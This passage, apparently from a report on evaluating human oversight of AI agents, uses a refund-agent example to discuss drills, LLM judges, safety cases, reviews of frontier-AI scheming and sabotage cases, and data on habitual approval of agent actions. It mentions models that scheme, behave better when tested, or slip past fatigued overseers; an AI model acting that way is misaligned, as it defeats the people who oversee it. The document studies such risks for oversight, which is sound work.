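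The third scheme, a guide to human oversight from Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, goes through Article 14 of the AI Act paragraph by paragraph and lists measures for each. Its most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test the person overseeing it. In the guide's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and when training overseers.

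AESIA wants the mode to be available only in test environments, because it could cause a real error in live use. That would rule out planting wrong refunds during ordinary shifts, although the danger is small if the payment service reliably blocks them. The guide also recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, and it requires a way to shut the system down immediately, whatever its level of autonomy.

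An assessor who follows the guide mainly collects documents. The guide lists 32, of which 24 concern the Act's other requirements, such as data quality and cybersecurity. The remaining eight include a manual for the forced error mode, but no record of how many forced errors the overseers caught. The assessor should ask for that record first. The guide distinguishes levels of human involvement, such as approving each action beforehand or reviewing it afterwards, but it has no scale for how effective the oversight is. Two assessors could therefore read the same 32 documents and disagree about how effective it is.

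### Language models as raters

If the shop records 500 scenarios and each takes five minutes to rate, every manager on the panel has to spend about 42 hours rating. Language models are far cheaper. Han and Kim (2026) paid about 237 dollars for almost 130,000 ratings from five models in *Agreement Without Alignment*.

Models judge outputs well when the requirement is clear. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* with 2,458 pairs of an AI system's output and a requirement. Two groups of people had independently labelled whether each output met its requirement. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.81, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

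The best models were about as accurate as the human labellers. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates for met and unmet requirements. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7%, while the labellers averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On long records of coding agents at work, another model scored 89.4% and the labellers averaged 90.5%.

Most of the remaining errors came from models accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, or adding conditions that the requirement didn't contain. In the refund trial, a model might pass an overseer who paused the agent but left the duplicates open, or fail one who cancelled the right payment without writing down a reason. Models also did worse when they checked several requirements at once. With four or five per request, every model the researchers tried on the coding records lost accuracy, often by more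 than ten percentage points.

Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, including those that called for subjective preferences. They might have removed Statement 8 for the same reasons. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an OpenAI rubric for political bias. The rubric contains phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which different political traditions understand differently, but the model still has to decide each borderline case.

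Results on subjective criteria are weaker. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared how five models and three people rated answers to questions about culture. For answer quality, agreement between the models and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. For two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high.

Agreement in law covers a similar range. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model applying detailed criteria to legal answers agreed with three experts 79% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.59. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether passages from court documents sufficiently explained a predicted outcome, and their kappa with a legal expert was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. That study covered only 30 documents, so these values are rough.

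A panel of models can also agree for the wrong reasons. Han and Kim identified the parts of a rubric on which five models disagreed most and had one of the models rewrite them more clearly. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the models rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for more than two raters. Their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. A human panel could have the same problem. If kappa rises after the anchors are rewritten, the managers agree more, but they may have adopted the same mistake.

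*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) suggests why models agree so readily. It found that three models ranked 32 AI systems almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. Sharing only the rubric structure accounted for 62% of the models' total agreement. The models wrote sophisticated critiques but based their scores largely on superficial features. The 0.72 correlation is the relevant one for the refund shop, which has to judge individual scenarios.

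Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority of three to five answers from the same model reduced random errors, but more votes added little because the model's consistent errors remained. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable ratings that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. In another study it cites, a group of small models from different families agreed with human raters more closely than a single large model did. Using different models therefore makes more sense than asking one model many times.

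For the refund trial, a model could check the factual parts of the scale, such as whether the overseer pressed "pause" before the tenth duplicate, answering one question per request. The managers would rate whether a milder action would have been enough. If the shop wants a model to rate that too, the managers should first rate a random sample of perhaps 50 scenarios without seeing the model's ratings. The evaluator can then use kappa to compare how well the model agrees with the managers and how well the managers agree with one another. If the managers' kappa with one another is only 0.41, the shop should improve the scale before bringing in a model.

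### Errors with scores, matrices and checklists

Because the rating scale is only ordinal, the evaluator should report how many scenarios got each level, and how many met the required level, instead of an average. For example, suppose the required level is 3. One group of overseers gets level 3 in all ten of its scenarios, while another gets level 4 in five and level 2 in five. Both groups average 3, but the first passes every scenario and the second fails half.

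Averaging can also hide a critical weakness behind good results. In VDE SPEC 90012, the assessor converts the grades A to G into the numbers 0 to 6 and takes rounded averages. If the shop changed its agent so that a person approved every refund, two oversight indicators would apply. If one got an A for documentation and the approval screen, and the other got a G because nobody had designed a handover, human oversight would average (0 + 6) / 2 = 3, a D. If the two other accountability criteria each got an A, accountability as a whole would average (0 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1, so the label would show a B even though nobody could take over the system.

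Hauschke and Hildebrandt include a veto, by which a G on certain indicators makes the whole criterion a G. But none of the oversight indicators has this veto, and there is no veto when criteria are combined into a value. Hauschke and Hildebrandt let buyers and regulators set minimum levels. A buyer who cares about control should therefore set a minimum for the handover indicator and ignore the overall letter.

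Risk matrices cause a related problem. A matrix sorts each risk into a row for frequency and a column for severity, and the cell where they meet gives its priority. Suppose the shop counts up to 10 cases a month as "rare" and 11 to 100 as "occasional", and a loss of 101 to 1,000 euros per case as "medium". The matrix gives medium priority to occasional medium losses and low priority to rare ones. One fault occurs 11 times a month and costs 110 euros each time, or 1,210 euros a month. Another occurs 9 times a month and costs 900 euros each time, or 8,100 euros a month. The second fault costs almost seven times as much but gets the lower priority.

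Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that such errors are hard to avoid. By his analysis, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. If frequent problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as with refunds, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Cox also derived rules for better matrices. For example, no highest-priority cell should share an edge with a lowest-priority cell. But neighbouring priorities can still be in the wrong order, as they are here.

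Many organizations like matrices because they are quick and get people to discuss risks they would otherwise ignore. That is a fair reason to use one for a first discussion. If the shop knows a risk's frequency and cost, it should multiply them instead. Otherwise, it should write its estimates and their uncertainty next to each cell, so that a later reader can see how close a risk was to the cell's boundary.

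Checklists fail in a simpler way, because people can tick a box without doing the work. In a 2012 study, Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations on children. According to the hospital's records, staff fully complied with the safety checklist before the first incision every time, but they actually carried out an average of 4 of the 13 checks, and no team completed all of them.

The remedy is to require evidence for each tick, such as the log of the drill in which the overseer paused the agent, and to have someone repeat a random sample of the checks. The sample can be small. If 8 of 40 ticks are false, rechecking 10 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one, and a single false tick is enough reason to recheck the other 30.

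## Combining the evidence and deciding whether it is enough

The refund shop now has response times in seconds, yes-or-no results from function tests, a count of the wrong refunds its overseers stopped, and ratings on a four-level scale. These results have no common unit, so the shop can't add them up. Someone has to explain how they fit together and whether they are enough. They can do this with an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. If the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

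Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces their wider use to a British committee on workplace safety in the 1970s. The committee had observed that fixed lists of safety measures encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they became law. A safety case instead requires a company to argue that its own plant is safe, which it cannot do without examining the plant.

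### The refund agent's case

The top claim is the conclusion the reader should accept. For the shop, it could be "When the refund agent pays out money it should not, the overseer can intervene appropriately and in time." The claim applies to the current version of the agent during a busy hour with one overseer on duty. It leaves out wrongly refused refunds because the shop has no evidence about them.

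The top claim rests on five sub-claims, because to stop a wrong refund, the overseer has to notice it, choose a suitable action and finish in time, and the controls have to work. Each piece of evidence counts only if some condition holds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call such a condition a side-claim and note that side-claims are often the main source of remaining doubt.

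| Sub-claim | Evidence | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There is enough time | Based on the drills, about 92% of interventions finish within 600 seconds | The drills had a realistic workload |
| 2. The controls work in every state | All 48 combinations passed, and the agent paused within 5 seconds in all 299 trials | The list of states is complete enough |
| 3. A paused agent can't issue refunds | Engineers found no route to the payment service, either in the access rights or in tests | The engineers knew of every set of login details |
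| 4. Overseers catch wrong refunds | In a trial, they cancelled 28 of 30 planted refunds within 10 minutes | Overseers do as well on an ordinary day as in a trial |
| 5. Their actions are appropriate | Refund managers gave level 3 or 4 to 46 of 50 recorded scenarios | The managers applied the scale in the same way |

Engineers usually draw such a case as a tree, in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are called "goals", reasoning steps "strategies" and evidence "solutions", and there are also symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is named after its three main elements. A table is enough for five sub-claims, but a full case can contain thousands of reasoning steps.

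The notations make it easier to see when a step is missing. Feakins and colleagues criticize a CAE template for AI models in which test evidence sits directly below the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The template includes no argument for why those tests would be enough to rule out the risk.

### A doubt about the trial

The weakest part of the shop's case is probably the side-claim about ordinary days. The overseers in the trial knew that wrong refunds were coming, so they may have checked more carefully than usual.

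Specialists call this kind of doubt a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. The doubt about the trial is undercutting because it weakens the reason for believing that overseers catch refunds on ordinary days, without showing that they miss them.

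Under the rules in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim with even one unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top claim. The shop therefore can't yet conclude that the overseer can intervene, even though nobody has challenged the other four sub-claims. This is strict but reasonable, because working controls don't help an overseer who hasn't noticed anything wrong.

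The shop can respond by narrowing the claim to "An overseer who expects wrong refunds can intervene in time." The trial supports this claim, but it is useful only when the overseer expects mistakes. It might cover the day after a software update, if the shop warns the overseer that morning, but not the rest of the year.

Alternatively, the shop can look for new evidence. Suppose it runs a ten-week pilot and plants three wrong refunds a week in ordinary shifts, with the payment service blocking the money. The overseers cancel 24 of the 30. With so few cases, the drop from 28 could be chance, but the shop can't keep the earlier result just because it is better. The pilot resembles ordinary work more closely, and its result falls short of the required 27, so the undercutting doubt has become a rebutting one. The evidence now supports a weaker claim, that overseers catch roughly four in five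 wrong refunds in time, or at least 64% with 95% confidence.

### Multiplying confidence

A manager who has to approve the agent may prefer a single figure for the whole case. Suppose that, before the pilot, an evaluator was 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims. These figures are degrees of belief, not measured frequencies. Multiplying them gives

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

so the evaluator should be only 77% confident that all five are true. But this calculation is correct only if the sub-claims are independent. If they are all true or all false together, the answer is 95%. If no two of them can be false at the same time, the doubts add up and the answer is 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%.

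The shop's sub-claims aren't independent. For example, if the workload in the drills was unrealistically light, it may have been too light in the trial as well, and the overseers would then be both slower and less attentive than the evidence suggests. The right figure therefore lies between 75% and 95%, and the shop has no data to narrow that range. With 80% confidence in each sub-claim, the range would be 0% to 80%, which is too wide to be useful.

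Multiplying confidence figures is exact when each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, in which a developer has to take a dangerous AI function offline within a week of a novel cyberattack. That paper gives 48% confidence that the developer would detect the attack within a day, 81% that it would then revise its safety case within five days, and 56% that it would then take the system offline within another day. The product is 22%. The most cautious formula, which adds up the doubts, would have given zero.

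Researchers have proposed many more elaborate methods. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve:

- Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one claim depends on the probabilities of others.
- Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish evidence against a claim from a mere lack of evidence.
- One used weighted averages.

The proposers had mostly shown that their method gave a plausible answer in one example. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could and then changed them slightly to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had one that wasn't suited to such changes.

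In one counterexample, a system had 21 hazards, and good evidence that engineers had dealt with all of them gave the safety claim a score of 0.80 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that was almost worthless. The score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence on the other 20 outweighed it. When they then counted 19 of the well-controlled hazards as one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.08. An engineer could therefore raise the score considerably by splitting hazards into smaller ones.

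With another method, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. Someone who doubts the list that much has no good reason to be 86% confident that the system is safe.

Graydon and Holloway found only two direct attempts to test whether any of the methods work, an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that the people who propose a method must prove that it works, and that nobody should rely on such a method to approve a critical system without much better evidence. Few of the proposals specified how much confidence is enough, so a result of 80% could mean that a system is ready or far from ready.

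Bloomfield and Rushby accept many of these criticisms but consider numbers useful in a more limited role. They no longer recommend plain multiplication except for chained steps. In their newer method, the formula depends on how the sub-claims are related. They say the counterexamples don't affect this method because reviewers must reject any badly supported sub-claim before calculating anything. In the example with 21 hazards, reviewers would end the assessment as soon as they found the bad evidence.

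This answers the objection, but the number then depends mostly on judgements the reviewers have already made. The new method can also give strange results. In one of its examples, tests give 95% confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying by 90% confidence that they are independent brings it down to 89.5%, which is less than the tests gave on their own. In the same way, the shop could oddly become less confident because its engineers had also checked the access rights.

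Avoiding numbers has risks too. Bloomfield and Rushby point to the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways. They also cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where managers relied on a calculated estimate of the risk while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. For the shop, the best use of the five figures is probably to find the sub-claim its evaluators trust least and spend the remaining test budget there.

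### Resolving doubts first

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the method they set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Reviewers first check whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the top claim. They then search for defeaters and try to resolve each one. They may calculate confidence only after these steps, and doing so is optional. The case is finished when no credible new information would change the conclusion.

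The search matters because people who write a case for their own system tend to look for evidence that supports it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that reviewers counter this confirmation bias by writing counter-claims and even whole counter-cases, which argue that the system does not have the property. A counter-case for the shop might argue that overseers stop checking after a few quiet weeks. Looking for evidence of this would probably have led someone to propose the pilot much earlier.

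Some doubts remain no matter how long the search lasts. Reviewers may accept a doubt as residual if its risk is small, but they also have to consider how many such doubts there are. For example, ten minor warnings from a code checker may be acceptable when a hundred are not. If a single doubt poses too large a risk, reviewers can't accept it as residual, so the developer has to remove the problem or reduce the risk.

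The weakness of Assurance 2.0 is that people must judge what counts as "credible". A team that doesn't want to find problems can search half-heartedly, find none and declare the case finished.

### The Nimrod review

The best-known bad safety case was for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and had cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

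In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they used the case to document its safety instead of finding out whether it was safe. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned the case from the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and accepted it with little challenge (Human Factors 101, *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

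In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He also listed other failings, including obscure language, excessive length and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. He had proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for dangers. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later rejected the idea.

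A new name would probably not have helped much if the same company had written the document for the same uncritical customer. Independent challenge is more promising, provided the reviewers have time, access to the evidence and no stake in the answer. Publishing the evidence against a claim alongside the evidence for it also helps, because readers can then judge whether the authors dealt properly with the counterevidence. The shop could do this simply by putting both results, 28 of 30 and 24 of 30, in the same row of its table.

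### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to use safety cases too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research topic in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is harder to make them rigorous for AI models than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

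One of the most detailed public examples is Google DeepMind's 2025 case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim is that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

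*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of this case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, but found serious gaps.

Google DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above a billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

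They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need top human-level stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues answered with two accidents that involved no stealth: the Knight Capital trading failure of 2012 and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own billion-dollar limit, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated two billion dollars or more in the United Kingdom alone, which is enough to refute the claim that such harm can't happen.

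The test results supported a narrower claim than the one Google DeepMind made. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use. They rated the support in words rather than numbers because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

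One of the three counter-cases concerns human oversight. The safety case compares the model to an employee under supervision, but doesn't specify what that supervision involves. An AI system can act faster than an employee and produce more than anyone can review, and the people checking it are prone to automation bias and tire of alerts. An evaluator of user controllability would want the evidence missing here, such as how much output each overseer has to check and how many planted errors they catch.

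Google DeepMind had listed some doubts itself but hadn't explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. But the reviewers had little contact with the company, so some of the missing material may exist. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release or it was only a research exercise, which would justify lower standards.

More generally, Feakins and colleagues criticize most safety cases for frontier AI for relying on tests that found nothing dangerous in the finished model. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and testing is only one step. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that tests of the product aren't enough without evidence about how the developer works.

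Anthropic has invited outside criticism before publication. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, examines the company's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR saw an unredacted version of the report and graded each objection as minor, significant or critical, with critical meaning that it would probably overturn the main conclusion. METR found no critical objections and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

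METR did have two major objections. The model might notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which is the same problem as with the shop's overseers. And the main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is legitimate evidence, but it couldn't have justified the release because it didn't exist yet.

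Outsiders can also notice dangers that a developer has left out. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR pointed out that Anthropic had considered AI fully automating AI research, but not AI greatly speeding up the research before then. Anthropic has also published criticism that it didn't fully accept, releasing *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) together with critical reviews from METR and one of Anthropic's own teams.

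Such reviews remain voluntary. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. Even a thorough review has limits because, as Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, outsiders can't confirm that the model a developer assessed is the one it released.

### The decision

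The evaluator should report only which claims the evidence supports. Someone else should decide whether that is enough to use the agent, because the decision also depends on what the shop gains from the agent and how much loss it will tolerate. This could be the shop's head of customer service, who is responsible for wrong refunds. It shouldn't be the developer, who gets paid only if the shop uses the agent.

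For frontier models, the developer usually decides whether the evidence is enough. Sometimes it decides against its commercial interest. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these choices. A regulator who sees only the results can't tell whether a provider stopped testing because it had enough evidence or because the results looked good.

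Whoever wants to use or sell the system should bear the burden of proof, because they control most of the evidence and benefit from a release. For example, if nobody knows whether a paused agent can still issue refunds, evaluators should assume it can, even if no critic has demonstrated such a refund.

How much proof to demand depends on the possible harm. Barrett and colleagues consider how severe the harm would be, how widely people would be exposed to it and how well they could control it. Refusing approval also has drawbacks, which the decision-maker should compare with the risk. For example, requiring the refund agent to be perfect would preserve a manual process in which the shop's clerks caught only 85% of wrong refunds.

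A failed statement should block the release if the harm is serious and neither another safeguard nor a restriction on use can prevent it. The clearest example is the shop's veto condition, which is that a paused agent must not issue refunds. By contrast, if overseers can't start a reversal without a developer's help, the shop can keep a developer on call until someone fixes the screen.

The pilot's result of 24 out of 30 lies between these two cases. At that rate the shop loses about 240 euros a month, which is above its limit of 200. The shop shouldn't lower its requirement after seeing the result, but it can record the failure and restrict the agent. Suppose 3 of the month's 30 wrong refunds are above 100 euros and together account for half of the 1,200 euros at stake. If a second clerk has to approve all refunds above 100 euros and stops 90% of the wrong ones, the shop loses about 60 euros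 a month on large refunds and 120 on small ones, or 180 in total.

Someone other than the overseer has to give the approval. Checking the most expensive tenth of refunds takes about 20 minutes in a busy hour. An overseer who also did this would have less time than the overseers in the pilot had, so the evidence from the pilot would no longer apply.

The head of customer service could write the conditional approval like this:

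- **Permitted use:** The current version of the agent may issue refunds of up to 100 euros by itself, at no more than 120 refunds an hour, with one overseer on duty.
- **Extra safeguard:** A second clerk approves every larger refund before payment.
- **Known failure:** Overseers cancelled 24 of 30 planted refunds in time. The requirement was 27.
- **Reason for accepting it:** With the extra safeguard, the expected loss is 180 euros a month, and the limit is 200.
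- **End of approval:** The approval ends after three months. It ends earlier if a paused agent issues any refund, if the loss in any month exceeds 200 euros, or if the shop changes the agent, the payment service or the overseer's screen.

The last condition resembles part of the Anthropic report that METR reviewed, which lists the "load-bearing" claims that must stay true for the assessment to cover later models. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues wanted Google DeepMind to explain which observed behaviour would invalidate the safety case.

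The three-month limit matters because the estimate is uncertain. If overseers catch only 64% of wrong refunds, the lowest plausible rate given the pilot, the shop would lose about 276 euros a month and exceed its loss limit. The end date also keeps the burden of proof on those who want the agent to continue. If nobody produces new evidence by then, the agent stops issuing refunds, even if no critic has shown that it has become unsafe.

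## Checking controllability in use

The evidence behind the refund shop's approval covers one version of the agent, one workload and one group of overseers. The shop can keep records during use that help show whether this evidence still applies, but most of these records are easy to misread.

### Why an evaluation goes out of date

The software being tested may change before the results are published. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, includes a security comparison between Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, and OpenAI's Codex. The testers used the versions available on 17 July. OpenAI released a new version of one of the tested features shortly before the article appeared, and Anthropic noted that this could change the results.

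The work people give an agent changes too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A test of whether people notice faulty repairs would have covered a third of sessions in October but less than a fifth in April. The shop would have the same problem if it started selling furniture and got many requests for partial refunds, which its tests didn't include.

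Changes in users' habits are harder to see because nobody announces them. Claude Code users can create rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt, the message that asks whether the agent may take an action. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A trial in which every command triggered a prompt would be a poor measure of how users with such rules oversee the agent.

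### What an operator can record

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, such as pauses and cancelled payments | A sudden change in the agent or its overseers | Whether there were more faults or people were more alert |
| Approvals | How much people let through | Whether they read it first |
| Time to stop | Whether people or controls are getting slower | Anything about faults that nobody stopped |
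| Reversals | Mistakes that people found late | Mistakes that nobody found |
| Near misses | New ways in which the agent can fail | How often it fails, since a safeguard or a person has to notice |
| Unannounced drills | The share of planted errors that people catch during ordinary work | How people handle errors that nobody thought of planting |

The time to stop is especially misleading on its own. Suppose the agent issues ten wrong refunds in a month, and the overseers cancel eight of them after 300 seconds on average. The next month they cancel only the five most obvious of ten, after 120 seconds on average. The average time falls by three minutes, but the number of missed refunds rises from two to five. The shop should always report the number of missed faults next to the time.

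That number is usually unknown, which is why drills are valuable. In a drill, the shop knows how many wrong refunds it planted, so it can calculate what share the overseers caught. For real mistakes, it has to look for the misses itself, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain. Comparing all refunds with the orders each night would reveal wrong amounts, and a clerk could check a random sample for refunds the shop didn't owe at all.

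### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has some of the best public data on how people oversee an agent in ordinary work. At the time, Claude Code required approval before each action by default, but users could switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

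More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting on an instruction and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, so more automatic approval doesn't have to mean less oversight.

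This is plausible, but the two percentages don't establish it. Anthropic itself notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings encourage beginners to approve each action. People who dislike the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are defensible, since the interruption rate nearly doubles from 5% to 9% but 91% of turns still go uninterrupted.

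The choice of denominator could reverse the result. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that one instruction led to about 5 actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. The study rated knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code, but if the same figures held for new and experienced users, new users would interrupt 1 time per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. A shop that reports interventions should state whether it counts them per hour, per refund or per wrong refund.

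Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by reason, and reports that the most common was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people already had the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing harm wasn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. The interruption rate is therefore better evidence of user controllability in ISO/IEC's broad sense than of intervenability.

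An intervention count is easier to interpret alongside an outcome measured over the same period. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff probably intervened less because the agent needed less help. If the success rate had fallen, the same drop in interventions would have been a warning.

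### Why an approval rate doesn't measure oversight

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the most careful users may have switched to another mode. Any of these could raise the approval rate, so the rate alone can't show which occurred.

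The quality of oversight can vary widely even when the approval rate stays the same. Suppose 10 of 1,000 approval prompts are for harmful actions. One overseer refuses all 10 and also 20 harmless ones, while another refuses 30 harmless ones and approves all 10 harmful ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts. A perfect overseer would refuse only the 10 harmful ones and approve 99%, so a higher approval rate can reflect better oversight.

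Telling the two overseers apart requires knowing which prompts were harmful. An independent reviewer could check a random sample of the prompts each overseer approved. All 10 harmful prompts are among the second overseer's 970 approvals, so a sample of 100 has about a two in three chance of including at least one, and a sample of 250 has a 95% chance. If harmful prompts are much rarer than this, planting some takes less work than searching for them.

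Evaluators can also compare how often users reject different kinds of request. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of requests for single actions. This suggests that users examine plans before the work starts. However, a plan is more a matter of taste than a routine command, so part of the gap would exist even if users read everything with equal care.

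Research on developers suggests that many approvals are automatic. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%). Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be partly because they rely on agents more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. A training record showing that overseers know the risks is therefore weak evidence that they check for them.

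Software can make the problem worse by learning from such approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that permission systems shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. If the refund agent stopped asking about large refunds because the second clerk had approved the last 50, it would remove a safeguard even though the clerk may have approved those refunds without looking at them.

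### People compared with automated review

Anthropic responded to habitual approval with "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Anthropic said auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

For the main experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ever ran.

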